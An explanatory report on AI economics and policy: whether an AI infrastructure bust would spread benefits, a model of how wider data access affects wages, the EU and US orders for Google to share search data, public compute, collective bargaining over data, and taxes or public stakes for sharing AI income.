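Investors in new infrastructure have often lost money even when the technology succeeded. British railway shares lost well over half their value in the five years after the boom of 1845, but passengers and businesses used many of the new lines for generations. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet companies and their customers later benefited from the cheap capacity.

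AI users might gain less from a similar collapse. Railway tracks and fibre-optic cables last for decades, while today's chips may be uneconomic to run within a few years. The buildings and power connections would be more useful than the chips, as their contracts suggest. At one site for Anthropic's chips, the first building lease lasts ten years and can be extended for ten more, compared with five years for the TPUs.

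A collapse also wouldn't necessarily make the industry less concentrated. After both earlier booms, stronger companies bought weaker ones or took over their networks cheaply. Google could buy a failed competitor's data centres in the same way, because its advertising business would still bring in money.

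## What would wider access or wider ownership change?

Competition or a crash may not spread data, compute and know-how more widely, so some economists and governments want to do it deliberately. One approach is to give more firms access to the assets, for example by making a large company share its data. The other is to leave the assets where they are and give more people a share of the income from them.

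Wider access and wider ownership help different people. If a small insurer gets a large competitor's records, it may win some of that competitor's customers, but a household with no shares gets at most a cheaper policy. If the household instead gets shares in the large insurer, it receives dividends and the small insurer is no better off. Barr similarly considers competition important for sharing the gains from AI but not enough by itself.

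### What happens when more firms have data

In Groh's model, data tells a firm how profitable it will be. Every firm has to rent capital, such as machines, before it hires workers. Firms with data know how much business to expect when they rent, while the others have to guess. Both kinds can adjust their workforce later. A firm's revenue is:

$$R = A\,G(K,N)^{\theta}$$

A is the firm's profitability, K its capital and N its number of workers. G combines capital and labour with an elasticity of substitution σ. Returns diminish because θ is below one.

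Suppose there are 100 firms, 100 machines and 100 workers. Half the firms turn out to have no customers (A is 0) and the other half are busy (A is 2). θ is 0.5, and capital and labour have equal weight. Without data, every firm rents one machine and half the machines stand idle. With data, the 50 busy firms rent two machines each. Groh proves general results and gives no figures, but solving the model's equations for this example produces the following incomes:

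| | Complements (σ = 0.5), no firm has data | Complements, all firms have data | Substitutes (σ = 4), no firm has data | Substitutes, all firms have data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 19 | 35 | 38 | 35 |
| Income of capital owners | 38 | 35 | 23 | 35 |
| Firms' profits | 58 | 71 | 61 | 71 |
| Total | 115 | 141 | 122 | 141 |

When capital and labour are complements, a busy firm with only one machine has little use for extra workers, so wages are low. With data, idle machines go to the busy firms, and wages nearly double. When capital and labour are substitutes, a busy firm without data hires more people to make up for its missing machines, which keeps wages high. With data, it no longer needs to do this, so wages fall slightly even though total income rises.

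Groh proves that if σ is at most one, wages always rise as more firms get data. If σ is above one but below 1/(1−θ), which is 2 in this example, wages are still higher when every firm has data than when none does. Most published estimates of σ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the model suggests that wider access would raise wages.

Wider access to data would also narrow the profit gap between firms. With σ at 0.5, a firm with data earns 0.31 more than one without when almost no other firms have it, but only 0.22 more when nearly all do. Wages rise as more firms get data, which reduces profits most at the firms with data because they spend more on workers.

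### What if one company sells the data?

A company that controls the data may not want every firm to have it. In the model, the company can supply any number of firms at no cost, and each firm will pay up to the amount the data adds to its profit. But the more firms it sells to, the less each will pay.

Groh finds that the seller supplies data to every firm if σ is between 1 and 1/(1−θ), but withholds it from some firms if capital and labour are strong enough complements or substitutes. Withholding data hurts workers only when capital and labour are strong complements. When they are strong substitutes, it hurts the owners of capital instead, and wages are higher than under competition because firms without data rely on workers to adjust to demand.

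Groh considers strong complements the realistic case, but the proof shows only that σ must be below some threshold, not where that threshold is. In the example above, the seller does best by supplying every firm when σ is 0.5 or 0.3, and starts to restrict supply only at much lower values, such as 0.1. The published estimates of σ would therefore be too high for a monopoly to hurt workers in this way, although different assumptions about firms' profitability could move the threshold. The model supports wider access more strongly than it supports the claim that a monopoly seller lowers wages.

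It also assumes that the data already exists, so it can't show whether companies would collect less if they had to share it. In the model, data is a forecast of a firm's own business. An insurer's claims records can provide that kind of forecast, but the text used to train a language model mostly can't.

### Making Google share its search data

The main real-world test of forced data sharing is the requirement that Google share its search data, and the first attempt failed. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer some of this data to other search engines. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This and a second threshold removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026).

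The search data Google offered was on average four and a half months old. A full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, rising with the buyer's revenue. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample. Low demand was to be expected, because Google's filter removed rare queries, and the Cliqz experiment found that those are the queries a small search engine mainly needs help with.

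In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to offer better data, on terms set out in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. AI chatbots that search the web can also apply, but they may not use the data to train general-purpose models. Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years in business or more than €50 million of investment. Google can normally charge no more than the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return. In Groh's model, this is close to the price under competition, which equals the cost of supplying the data.

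Google's strongest objection is about privacy. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says Europeans' searches would go to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data* (2026). Google also told reporters in April that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the rules the Commission was then proposing.

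The Commission replies that the final rules combine technical protections with audits and contracts. Google must remove account names and exact times, leave out queries with rare words, and make sure each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. Recipients may not try to identify anyone. But leaving out queries with rare words also removes some of the rare queries that competitors need most.

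A company that has to share its data may also have less reason to collect it. The Commission argues that Google will keep its incentives because it doesn't have to share its algorithms and hands over only part of the data. Each recipient can get data for at most five years, which should encourage it to develop its own technology. These arguments are plausible but untested. Google must set its final price by January 2027, and it has asked an EU court to suspend the order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports.

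The American requirement for Google to share search data is also unfinished. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had an illegal search monopoly. According to Fortune (2025), his remedy lasts six years and requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and records of how users interact with results, but no advertising data. A committee of technical experts helps supervise it.

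Google argues that sharing data could expose trade secrets and that winning its appeal would not undo the harm, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In May 2026, Judge Mehta refused to pause the remedy because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet identify concrete harm. MLex (2026) reports that Google will get 45 days' notice before any competitor receives data, so it can ask for a pause again. In October, Google and the enforcers were still arguing over what the order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

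Critics disagree about what the American remedy should achieve. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the courts let Google keep its competitive weapons. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies can succeed even if Google stays on top. Allcott and colleagues' simulation gives a reason to judge the remedies by more than market share, because it predicted that Google's data would slightly improve Bing's results without winning Bing customers.

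### Public computers

Governments can widen access to computing power without taking anything from private companies, but public schemes are tiny compared with what the industry has. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as powerful as one H100. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. Together they have roughly 0.15 per cent of the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025, and less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using. In the United States, a pilot scheme for researchers relies partly on computing time that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute.

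The EU also plans "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If these were GB200s, one site would have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. But if the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the site's share would fall to about 0.2 per cent by the end of 2027.

The main difficulty with public compute is cost. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at March 2026 prices would cost about $206 million, and a government that bought chips would have to keep replacing them. 10,000 chips would give 200 research groups 50 each, which is enough to study open-weight models and check some of the companies' claims, but far too few to train a competitor to the leading models. Public compute is therefore a more realistic remedy for universities than for firms that want to challenge OpenAI.

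### Bargaining over data

People who produce data could also bargain for a share of the income from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that they need to bargain in groups, because information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy.

Suppose ten newspapers each spend $1 million on reporting, and an AI developer needs articles from only three. Each newspaper would rather accept $10,000 than nothing, so they undercut one another until the price covers very little of the cost of reporting. If they bargain through one organisation, the developer has to agree terms with it or do without articles from all ten. The terms could also limit how the developer uses the articles.

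A group of data sellers that agree on a price can look like a cartel and may break competition law. A high price could also shut out small AI developers, while OpenAI and Google could easily pay it. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create clear exemptions from competition law for these groups. They suggest that small developers could buy specialised data suited to their products. They also argue that AI will suffer if people stop producing good information, or keep it secret, because nobody pays them for it.

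A group's bargaining power also depends on whether the developer can manage without its data. Doctors with unusual case notes may therefore get better terms than people who write ordinary web pages.

Vincent and colleagues did not test their proposal. The closest real example is Australia's 2021 law on bargaining between news publishers and online platforms. Google and Meta agreed to pay publishers after it passed, but Meta announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals.

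### Skills, capital and AI

Payments for data would go to the people who produced it, but other proposals would pay everyone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares several of these broader proposals, assuming that AI can eventually do every economically valuable task better than people.

The paper ranks skills as the most equally held asset, because everyone has one brain and nobody can acquire more. Capital comes next, since people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. The paper predicts that AI software will be the least equally held, because a handful of companies dominate the market. It cites Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. It gives no such figure for AI, so its prediction that AI will rank last is reasonable but unmeasured.

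Inequality then depends on which of the three earns the income. The paper represents the economy's output as:

$$Y = F\big(K,\,G(H, AI)\big)$$

Physical capital, including chips and robots, needs instructions from either human cognitive work or AI software, so capital and instructions are complements. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work is the bottleneck, so software's share of income eventually falls towards zero and workers keep a substantial share.

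Once AI can do every essential task, hardware replaces people as the bottleneck. In the long run, all income goes to physical capital, so inequality depends only on who owns it. The paper therefore favours policies aimed at physical capital, such as chips and robots, over policies aimed at software.

Suppose ten households live entirely on capital income. One receives $910,000 a year and the others $10,000 each, so the Gini coefficient is 0.81. A 30 per cent tax on this income raises $300,000, which the government divides equally. The richest household ends up with $667,000 and the others with $37,000 each, and the Gini falls by 30 per cent to 0.57. Taking 30 per cent of the capital itself and giving every household an equal share of it would produce the same incomes, but it would also change who owns the capital.

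The paper calls the second approach universal basic capital. Payments from it grow automatically with capital income, whereas a government can let a cash payment fall behind. But people must not be able to sell their stakes, because people short of money would sell to wealthier people and ownership would become concentrated again.

The table gives the paper's long-run results when AI can do everything, and adds how far each policy has been tried. Under every policy except universal basic capital, the government pays out the revenue in equal shares.

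| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower | No, though public investment funds are similar |
| Tax on capital or compute | Unchanged | Lower | Capital taxes are common; paying out the revenue equally is not |
| Permits to build compute or robots | Unchanged | Lower | No |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain | Partly; Switzerland returns some of its carbon levy to residents |
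| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain | The tax is common; paying it out equally is not |
| Tax on AI use, such as tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |

According to the paper, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because ownership of AI is so concentrated. The tax stops working only when software's share of income is negligible, and the paper gives no date for that.

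These results show the direction of each effect but not its size. By design, the paper leaves out how people decide how much to save and how companies compete, so it can't estimate how much investment a tax would discourage. It also assumes that people stay in control of AI.

### Public stakes in AI companies

M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, has proposed a form of universal basic capital in which large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund that gives everyone an equal stake. American households hold about $74 trillion in shares, so a fund holding a tenth of that would be worth $7.4 trillion. If the companies earned 4 per cent of their market value in profit and paid it all out, each American would get roughly $870 a year. That would help poor households but wouldn't replace a wage.

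Many people would worry about political control. A government that owned part of every AI company might protect those companies from competitors, or use its votes to influence their models' answers. Non-voting shares would reduce the risk of such influence, and Anthropic's share structure shows that a company can separate income from votes. But a government that depended on AI dividends would still have a reason to keep profits high by protecting the companies from competitors.

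Two public funds show that parts of the idea can work. Norway's invests oil money in thousands of companies around the world, usually through small stakes. Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. But both funds bought their investments with money from natural resources, whereas Garman's would take shares from existing owners.

A government could buy shares in AI companies at the market price. That price already includes the profits investors expect, so the government would gain only if the companies did better than expected. Taking shares without paying for them would cost the government nothing at first, but investors will pay less for a new company's shares if they expect to lose some of them. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood see a broad stake in AI companies partly as insurance. It would pay most if AI made those companies enormously profitable,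 which may also be when workers lose the most.

### Taxes on capital and compute

The usual objection to taxing capital is that it will leave the country. A company can build its next data centre abroad or report its profits in a tax haven. The paper accepts that capital taxes may need international cooperation, but it also describes ways to make avoidance harder:

- Governments could sell permits before companies build data centres or robots, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. It is harder to hide a data centre that needs a permit than a profit.
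- They could base a company's contribution on its sales in the country, which is Garman's answer to capital flight.
- They could tax land, which can't move, or electricity, which meters already measure. But natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, so these taxes might not raise enough.

Taxes can also discourage investment, depending on their design. Suppose finance, upkeep and lost value cost a chip's owner $15,000 a year, and the owner rents the chip out for $20,600. The economic rent is the remaining $5,600. A 30 per cent tax on that is $1,680, so the chip is still worth buying. If a glut lowers the chip's earnings to $15,000, no tax is due. A flat tax of $1,680 per chip would still be due in a glut and the owner would lose money, so companies would buy fewer chips. Taxing only the economic rent is better in principle, but tax officials would have to know the chip's true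 cost, and companies can't agree how long chips last.

In countries with few data centres, much of the income from AI goes to foreign owners. According to the paper, this can make incomes within a country more equal while leaving the country as a whole poorer. A tax on local sales or consumption would still raise money from people's use of foreign AI.

Consumption taxes discourage investment less than capital taxes do, but they take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn. Dividing the revenue equally among households can more than make up for this. With a 10 per cent tax, a household that spends $20,000 pays $2,000 and one that spends $200,000 pays $20,000. If there are equal numbers of both, each gets $11,000 back, so the poorer household gains $9,000. The tax would raise less if AI systems used much of the economy's output for something other than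 human consumption, such as building more data centres.

No country has permanently introduced a universal basic income. The paper reports that pilot schemes generally improved people's well-being and had little effect on how much they worked. But the pilots tested only the payments, not the taxes needed to fund them for everyone.
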